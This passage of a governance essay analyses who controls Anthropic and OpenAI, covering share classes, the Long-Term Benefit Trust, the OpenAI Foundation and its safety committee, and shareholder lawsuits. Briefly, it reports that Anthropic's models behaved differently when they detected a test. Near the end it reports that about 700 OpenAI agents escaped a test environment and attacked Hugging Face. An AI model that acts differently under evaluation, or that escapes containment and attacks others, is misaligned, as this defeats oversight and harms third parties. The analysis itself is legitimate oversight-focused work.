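Defenders can answer that the duty is mandatory on paper. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance. More importantly, well-meaning directors need permission to refuse a high bid. Without it, even a conscientious board could be sued for refusing to sell to a reckless buyer.

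PBC status removes a legal obstacle for directors who already want to put the mission first, as its defenders argue. But its critics are right that it gives nobody outside the company a practical way to make unwilling directors do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI would both need something beyond the statute to restrain a board that had stopped caring about the mission.

### Suits over safety promises and safety delays

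Investors can also sue under federal securities law, even if they own only one share. These suits concern whether a company told the truth. A company that handles a model recklessly but lawfully can still lose in court for having described itself as careful.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares issued under a registration statement sue if the statement misstated an important fact or left out one that it should have contained. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

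Suppose an AI company's registration statement says it completes a set of biological-weapons tests before every release, but it has twice skipped them. After an accident reveals this, the shares fall from an offer price of $83 to $60. An investor who then sells 1,000 shares can claim up to $23,000, less any part of the fall that the company shows had another cause. An investor who paid $88.91 on the exchange would also have to measure the loss from $83, because the law doesn't count any amount paid above the offer price. People harmed in the accident would receive nothing from this suit.

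Statements made after the offering, such as in a blog post or on a call with analysts, fall under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule covers any purchase or sale of shares, but plaintiffs must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

A safety delay can lead to a suit under the same rule. A chief executive might tell analysts in April that a model will launch in June, after the safety team has warned that it will not be ready before September. If the company's shares fall when it announces the delay in June, investors can argue that the chief executive misled them in April, without having to show that the delay was wrong. Their case would be much weaker if the company had said nothing about timing, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not breach the part of the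 rule that covers misleading statements.

Companies can reduce both risks by warning investors in advance. Law360 counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's registration statement. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, highlights the warnings that Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. An investor who lost money from either problem would struggle to claim that the company had hidden it. Anthropic's founders also wrote in the prospectus that they had held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This serves as a warning to buyers that the company may do so again, but it is also a factual claim, and Anthropic could be liable if it were untrue.

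Securities law therefore increases a company's liability for breaking a specific safety promise. It also gives companies a reason to make fewer such promises, since courts usually dismiss claims over vague aspirations. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's registration statement plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Legal caution could explain the modest promises, but it is a poor explanation for playing down the danger, because section 11 punishes companies for leaving out known risks.

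### Controlling shareholders and company records

Shareholders who control a company owe duties to it and to its other shareholders. Their main duty is not to enrich themselves at the others' expense, for instance by making the company buy a data centre from them at twice its value. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed these duties and defined who owes them. A controller is now someone who has most of the votes for directors, can choose a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and managerial power that amounts to control.

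Under this definition, Anthropic appears to have two controllers, the Trust and the founders' company, and OpenAI Group has one, the OpenAI Foundation. A deal in which a controller has a personal interest is now protected from most challenges if either an informed committee of independent directors or a majority of the disinterested shareholders who vote approves it. Courts previously required both approvals before deferring to such a deal, and both remain necessary when a controller buys out the other shareholders. Controllers also no longer owe damages for carelessness. Simmerman and colleagues note that Delaware's Supreme Court has upheld the new law.

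These rules do little for investors who think a mission body is wasting their money. Fried and Reiter object that both AI companies let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice. A trustee who owns no shares gains nothing personally by insisting on a costly delay, so a claim of self-dealing would fail. A claim of carelessness could no longer win damages from the Trust as a controller. Founders who own shares and might do business with the company are more exposed to legal claims. Gibson Dunn points out that the PBC statute protects directors' decisions but does not by its terms settle claims against a controller.

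The 2025 law also limited what shareholders can learn before they sue. Section 220 lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect a company's records, but these are now mostly restricted to formal documents such as board minutes, papers given to directors and annual financial statements. Shareholders usually cannot get emails unless the company has failed to keep those formal records or they can show a compelling need.

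The judge in the MPower case noted twice that the plaintiffs could have inspected records before filing but hadn't. Gibson Dunn therefore advises boards to keep a record showing that they weighed all three interests. The law firm Akerman advises defendants to keep pointing out when plaintiffs skip the inspection. Shareholders who do inspect will mostly see the record that the board prepared. They would normally have to persuade a judge to let their case proceed before they could get an email in which an executive explains why a safety test was cancelled.

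## Anthropic: who can overrule whom

Anthropic tries to restrain its board through its share classes, which let the Trust elect four of the seven directors and the founders elect three. The Trust's side should therefore win any dispute by four votes to three. However, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of the Trust's four seats and let Anthropic's employees decide instead, which would leave the Trust's directors in a minority.

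### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement describes five classes of common stock, of which only Class A trades on Nasdaq. In the table, "the general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger or a shareholder's proposal.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Full | No end date |
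| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | No end date reported |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the seats the Trust does not fill | None | Once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
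| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors, with no general vote | None | No end date |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the powers of Class F and Class T together as if they counted in the same vote. The Class F vote decides general matters, while the Class T vote only fills most of the board seats. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

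The founders' share of the vote is far larger than their share of the equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A fund that Anthropic set up for donations holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders together therefore own about a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their equity, as they have promised, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. A founder could give away 98% of their equity and keep a say over the Class F share.

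In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra voting power for the first time. The company then asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing its offering, and announced the completion on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

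The founders' company has seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic also describes Ben Mann as a co-founder, but he is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Technology companies commonly give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's structure is unusual because Class T gives most of the board seats to people who own no part of the company.

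### Seven seats, one of them empty

The table shows the board in late October 2026. The names come from *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch article. The division of seats follows *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, updated for the founders' new voting power.

| Director | Background | Who elects the seat after the listing |
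|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president and co-founder | Founders |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder | Founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |
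| Vacant | | Trust |

Before the listing, investors holding voting preferred shares elected Razavi. Class F holders now decide who fills that seat, so the listing gave the founders control of the only seat that outside investors used to choose.

The vacancy has weakened the Trust for months. Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, which gave the Trust's appointees a majority, with four seats. Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned in May, ending that majority after only a few weeks, and the Trust had not chosen a replacement by late October. His departure left the board with three Trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter kept that rule, he can still break most ties until the Trust fills the seat. The Trust can begin looking for a candidate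 without anyone else's agreement, so the delay cannot be attributed to investors.

### The trustees and how they get there

Anthropic created the Trust and its Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment. Shareholders have no vote on the trustees.

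Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. One seat is empty.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors. None of them owns shares in Anthropic, but the prospect of a well-paid job there is also a financial interest, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove it. No evidence suggests that this prospect influenced Cuéllar as a trustee, but requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company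 would make their independence easier to believe.

Anthropic's influence over the choice of trustees is a related problem. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both effects are likely, because founders who care about safety will tend to choose trustees who care about it too, and those trustees may find it hard to believe that the founders have changed.

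### What the Trust can do without permission

Popular AI reports that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice, and they choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could do so only indirectly, through directors willing to block those decisions.

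The trustees also have a right to advance warning. Under the charter in force before the listing, loops found, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors but does not let them veto the transaction themselves.

The Trust can freely elect and remove directors in three of its four seats. 凤凰网 calls the fourth a "designated" seat. When the Trust names a director for this seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. If it does, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision, presumably through their Class E shares.

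Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, Anthropic could appoint her because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and a controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee.

The Trust and the founders can each be sure of choosing three directors, one short of the four votes needed for a majority of a full board. If the two sides oppose each other, the director in the designated seat decides, and the employees may choose that director.

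Defenders could reasonably see this as a sensible safeguard, because it stops a handful of trustees from taking over a company worth more than a trillion dollars against the wishes of both its founders and its staff. Many employees also know more about the models than the trustees do. But employees often own shares in the company they work for, and a long delay to a profitable model could cost them a lot of money. The structure therefore gives the deciding vote in a conflict between safety and profit to people who may have a personal stake in profit, whereas the trustees' main qualification is that they have none.

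### If the Trust wants to remove the chief executive

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model and should be removed. Only the board can dismiss him, and the trustees would first need to fill its vacant seat. Dismissal needs a majority, and the six current directors would tie three to three if the two sides voted against each other.

The Trust can fill the vacant seat immediately unless it is the designated one, which it may be. In that case, the nominating committee can refuse the Trust's candidate and call an employee vote. The founders would then campaign among people who work for them and may admire them, while the trustees would have to explain to staff, who have probably never met most of them, why they wanted a change.

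Once the board is full, the Trust's four directors still have to agree. They owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, and must use their own judgement, not follow the trustees' instructions. A director such as Hastings might share the trustees' worry and still think dismissing the chief executive would do more harm. The Trust could replace that director, but if the seat were the designated one, the committee could again refuse and leave the decision to the employees. Supporting the chief executive is not misconduct, so the Trust could hardly avoid the employee vote by alleging it.

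The Trust therefore wins if all four of its directors agree, or if it can replace those who don't. It also wins if one of the founders' three directors changes sides. Razavi, an investor and not a founder, seems the most likely to do so, although the founders could vote her off the board at the next election.

Amodei would keep some influence if he were dismissed as chief executive. He would remain a director, because the founders elect that seat and the Trust has no power over it. He would also keep his part in the Class F vote for as long as he belonged to the founders' company. The new chief executive would report to a board that included Amodei and his sister.

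Employees also have power because they can leave, and no charter can take that away. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger legal position against investors than those directors had, since shareholders cannot vote the trustees out in an ordinary election. However, they would be no better able than OpenAI's board to respond if most of the staff threatened to resign.

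The process could also be too slow, since finding a director, waiting for the committee and holding an employee vote could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. It is also unclear whether the board would decide on the release at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a decision. Delaware law lets a board take over any management decision, so the Trust's directors could insist on a vote, but only if they heard about the problem before the release.

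### If the founders want to weaken the Trust

If the founders came to see the Trust as an obstacle, the obvious way to weaken it would be to amend the charter. An amendment needs a proposal from the board and a majority of the general vote, and the founders can supply that majority alone. On a full board, the Trust's four directors could block the proposal. But while one of those four seats is empty, the founders' three directors might be able to pass it with the chief executive's deciding vote, if the rule granting that vote survived the listing.

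Delaware law adds another protection by giving the holders of a share class a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that class's special rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could reject an amendment that took away its right to elect directors. Similarly, under the charter that loops examined in October, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes.

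The Trust's designers nevertheless included what Morley and colleagues describe as a "failsafe", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, obtained an earlier version of the charter and described its thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under that version, 85% of shareholders' voting power would eventually be enough.

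That figure is no longer reliable, because Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and planned further changes for the listing. By early October, loops found no provision in the charter that allowed shareholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers and duties. Accounts of the listing documents agree that the structure can change but are vague about how. Lichtenberg reports that the Trust's power has no expiry date. Stokel-Walker reports that a change would need substantial agreement from several parties. According to KSL, the filing describes its provisions for the end of Class T as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

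The trust agreement was not public on October 7, when loops called on Anthropic to release it, and the Trust has no duty to make public filings. A separate voting agreement was not public then either. The Trust appears to be a party to it, and loops thought it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. It is unconfirmed whether either document was released with the listing papers. Without both, outsiders can say who elects the directors but cannot list every way to end the Trust.

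The old threshold would have a very different effect today if it still applied and counted Class F. All the Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so they could never reach 85% without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points:

**34.9 ÷ 49.9 = 69.9% of the Class A votes**

Part of that would come from their own Class A shares. Under such a rule, outside investors would have lost the power to dissolve the Trust by themselves. The founders would have gained a veto over dissolving it, but still could not have dissolved it alone. Amazon and Google would have little say, because Class N shares normally have no votes.

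Founders who wanted a weaker Trust might not need to amend anything. Anthropic has a say in choosing trustees and could encourage the Trust to appoint people who dislike confrontation. Anthropic could also offer a difficult trustee a job. The nominating committee could refuse a strong candidate for the designated seat, and the Trust might then propose a milder one to avoid losing an employee vote. Each step would look like ordinary business from outside, so it would be harder to detect than a charter amendment.

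KSL reports that if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". That requirement adds little to the loose balancing duty that directors of any PBC already have.

### If the founders disagree with each other

The founders' company casts the Class F vote as a block when a majority of its members (four of seven) agree. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

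Suppose a shareholder proposes an outside review of Anthropic's safety testing, and 60% of Class A votes support it. If four founders oppose the proposal, it fails, because those Class A votes make up only 29.9% of the general vote. If three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains, Class F divides in the same proportion as Class A, and the proposal passes with 60%.

| Founders' position | For, from Class A | For, from Class F | Total for | Result |
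|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more oppose | 29.9% | 0% | 29.9% | Fails |
| No majority | 29.9% | 30.1% | 60% | Passes |
| Four or more support | 29.9% | 50.1% | 80% | Passes |

A deadlock would therefore leave the general vote to Class A shareholders, including the founders, who own Class A shares individually. These shareholders could then elect the three directors whom the founders normally choose, while the Trust would still elect the other four. Outside investors could gain some influence over the board but not control, and they would lose that influence once four founders agreed again. This gives divided founders a good reason to compromise.

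Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With five members left, three can direct the Class F vote, and with three left, two can. If the last three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could cast 50.1% of the general vote by themselves.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then fill the three seats that the founders now control. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so that only about a third of the directors faced election in any year. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. Together, these changes would remove the Trust's main rival inside the company, but outside investors could still change the board only slowly.

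### Whether the Trust is powerless

Morley and colleagues defend the failsafe by arguing that nobody had tried such a structure before, so the company would need a way to correct it if the trustees proved incompetent or the design flawed. They also argue that the required majority should rise over time, because the company would learn from experience and its decisions would become more consequential.

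Fried and Reiter, who worry about investors, think the failsafe is one of the best parts of the design. They call it a "kill switch" and use the Ben & Jerry's dispute to explain why investors would want one. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's for this reason.

Stein-Perlman objected to the same provision in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If trustees know that shareholders can dismiss them, they may avoid the conflicts that Anthropic created the Trust to handle.

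Anthropic has since answered some of this. The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained showed that an ordinary majority could not abolish the Trust, but he wrote that his main concerns remained. He had also worried about a clause that lets long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake enforce the trust agreement in court. He was somewhat reassured when an independent person told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. When he wrote about the charter, the Trust had not yet filled a vacant board seat. It has since elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and the registration statement now sets out its right to elect most of the board. The registration statement is better evidence than a blog post because a false description in it could expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

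Stein-Perlman's demand for the trust agreement still stands after all these changes. So does his complaint that the Trust has never demonstrated its power, because electing respected executives who have no known quarrel with the founders does not show that the Trust could win a dispute with them. He worried mainly about investors, but the founders' new voting power makes investors much less able to act against the Trust without the founders, whom the Trust would most likely need to restrain.

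Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts, and that they can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. The designated seat supports this reading because the founders' three directors need only one more vote, though they can't be sure of getting it. The Trust isn't powerless, because it can win a conflict with the founders if the employees side with it or the nominating committee accepts its choice. But it probably can't beat the founders and the employees together.

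Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to the registration statement, trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees became known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics, not AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

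Trustees may not need technical expertise to choose good directors, and people with established reputations elsewhere may find it easier to defy a chief executive. A dispute over a dangerous model would be harder for them to handle. Anthropic's executives might say that a test result was harmless while its safety researchers said that it justified stopping the release. The trustees would have to decide whom to believe before deciding whether to replace a director, and they might have only days.

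## OpenAI: who can overrule whom

OpenAI concentrates power in a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and one of the Foundation's committees can stop a model's release. No founders hold a rival block of votes, and employees have no say in who joins the board. On paper, this makes the Foundation much stronger than Anthropic's Trust. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so any dispute between the two would mostly involve the same people.

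### How the Foundation kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the company, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. The revised plan kept the nonprofit in control, and the restructuring closed on those terms on October 28, 2025.

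This is good evidence that outsiders with legal power can overrule OpenAI's management. However, Jennings and Bonta had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not oppose the deal. Now that the deal has closed, they would have to go to court to force a change.

The nonprofit still lost a good deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who had opposed the original plan, compares the old and new structures. The nonprofit gave up its control of the company's management, its entitlement to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, and the right it had reserved to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

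In exchange, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since issued more shares, diluting these percentages, but its value has also risen. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September.

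### What investors can vote on

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N stock gives the Foundation the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors at any time and the sole power to appoint them, so investors cannot elect any. (Anthropic uses the same name for the shares that Amazon and Google hold, which have almost no voting rights.)

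They can, however, remove directors. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that a two-thirds shareholder vote is enough, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, the other shareholders have to supply two-thirds of the total from their 74%:

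**66.7 ÷ 74 = 90.1% of the other shareholders' votes**

Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors could remove three of the nine directors in a year and still not gain a seat, though the threat of removal might make directors more attentive to the share price.

The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company or its material assets, any change to its mission, and any new shares with a vote in director elections. The rule on new shares exempts some Class B shares, whose voting rights are not clear from the published terms. Investors cannot vote to end the Foundation's power, even if they think the Foundation is using it badly, so they have no equivalent of the failsafe at Anthropic that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

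### The safety clauses

The California Attorney General's Office set out its conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025. Delaware imposed nearly identical conditions in a statement of no objection the next day.

The most unusual condition is that OpenAI Group's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". Directors of an ordinary PBC, including Anthropic's, only have to balance shareholders' interests against the mission. If three more months of safety tests would cost $1 billion in sales, an Anthropic director may weigh the lost money against the risk, while an OpenAI director must ignore it.

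The rule has two gaps. First, as Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the charter does not define safety and security decisions. Stopping a model that could help make a bioweapon clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law or giving safety researchers fewer computers might not. Second, the rule excludes a motive but does not require a particular decision. A director could vote for a hasty release on the grounds that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner, and it would be hard to prove that money was the real reason.

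The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not OpenAI Group. It oversees safety practices in how models are developed and released. It can demand further precautions or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds OpenAI uses to judge safety. OpenAI Group must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. As with Anthropic's trust agreement, outsiders therefore know that the power exists but not its exact limits.

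The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all its board meetings and must receive everything its directors receive, including any further safety information. OpenAI Group must also provide the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

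A separate clause required at least one more Foundation director to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year. The California text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that an existing director had to give up a seat at the company. Delaware's version requires only that two Foundation directors, including Kolter, serve on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's. OpenAI could meet Delaware's requirement by appointing a new Foundation director, which it did.

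The remaining clauses keep the attorneys general informed and let them enforce the agreement. The Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. Its officials can also meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. Disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone.

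These clauses fill part of the gap in Delaware's PBC statute, which gives the public no way to sue a company for neglecting its mission. The two attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties to the charity. The Delaware Department of Justice describes Jennings as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

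### Nine people on both boards

The overlap between the boards has hardly changed since the restructuring.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on OpenAI Group's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on OpenAI Group's board. To replace that board, they would need a majority of the Foundation's directors, so at least four of the nine who sit on both boards would have to vote to remove themselves or close colleagues.

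Dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, may be even harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk. Schizer found that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whereas it used to require a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree, and three could block it. The account is secondhand and its source was a witness for OpenAI's opponent, but OpenAI could easily disprove it, if it is wrong, by publishing its bylaws.

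The overlap should matter less on safety questions, because directors must put the mission first in both roles, than on financial questions or in deciding what counts as a safety question. As Foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to the charity, but as OpenAI Group directors they must also consider investors. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on keeping the two roles separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

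OpenAI says it uses the same directors on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans before it acts, whereas part-time directors who saw only what management sent them would struggle to oversee such a complicated company. Separate boards might also fight in public, and the crisis of November 2023 showed how badly that can end for the directors who start it. But these are reasons to share information, which doesn't require the boards to share directors. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers, and the other Foundation directors could presumably do the same.

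The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an October assessment that appears to come from the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI, concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

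The Report Card is a campaign document and is ungenerous in places. For example, it accuses OpenAI of appointing a second separate director "at the last minute", although the appointment came weeks before the deadline. Its business examples show why the memorandum's requirement for a majority of independent directors offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI Group's board decides for itself who is independent. The examples do not show that any director made a bad decision about safety.

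Christiano's appointment is the best evidence for the defence, because a board that wanted a quiet committee would have been unlikely to choose him. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, until 2021, and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and safety committee on September 9, 2026, saying that it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He writes that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, is not on course to make that risk acceptable. He also says that he owns no OpenAI equity.

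Christiano's appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company, so public pressure may explain it as well as the structure does. Some readers of his statement were unconvinced, and one predicted that joining OpenAI would stop him from speaking frankly about AI companies. Christiano himself suggested the fairer test of judging OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

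### If the safety committee blocks a profitable release

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn $1 billion in its first three months. The company's staff judge it safe enough, but the committee wants three more months of tests. The committee can refuse approval on its own, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

Altman could argue that the committee's concern is not about safety or security. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell who would settle that dispute. If OpenAI Group released the model anyway, it would break a contract with the Foundation, which could sue or replace the company's directors. Either step would require votes from people who sit on both boards, some of whom might have just approved the release.

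A majority of the Foundation's directors could also weaken the committee by changing its members. The Foundation has to notify the attorneys general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of a change in the committee's membership. Six directors who were tired of delays might be able to replace the most cautious members with less cautious ones without telling the attorneys general, although the chair would still have to be someone who is not on OpenAI Group's board.

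Investors have much less power in this dispute. They cannot vote on the release or remove anyone from the Foundation's board. If they sued OpenAI Group's directors over the lost revenue, the directors could answer that the charter had forbidden them to consider that revenue.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Sworn testimony that a mission body acted is stronger evidence than a company's announcement. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) makes the sweeping claim that AI companies resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, which is hard to reconcile with this testimony. But Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so the delays don't show whether the committee would win a dispute. He gave few details, so outsiders cannot estimate what the delays cost.

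The power to stop a release also doesn't help when a model causes harm before it is released. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but it is not public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety". If he sees the nonprofit that way, the committee may not be getting the help it needs to find problems before the company reports them.

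### If the Foundation's stake shrinks

OpenAI needs enormous amounts of capital, and each new share it sells reduces the Foundation's percentage. Suppose the company has 100 shares and the Foundation owns 26 of them. When the company sells 30 new shares, the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 20%. If the buyers paid a fair price, the Foundation's shares are worth as much as before, because the company now has the buyers' money.

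Dilution would not change the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Bracy notes that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board through its Class N shares. But dilution would make it easier for investors to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes.

| Foundation's stake | Share of other investors' votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90.1% |
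| 20% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 74.1% |
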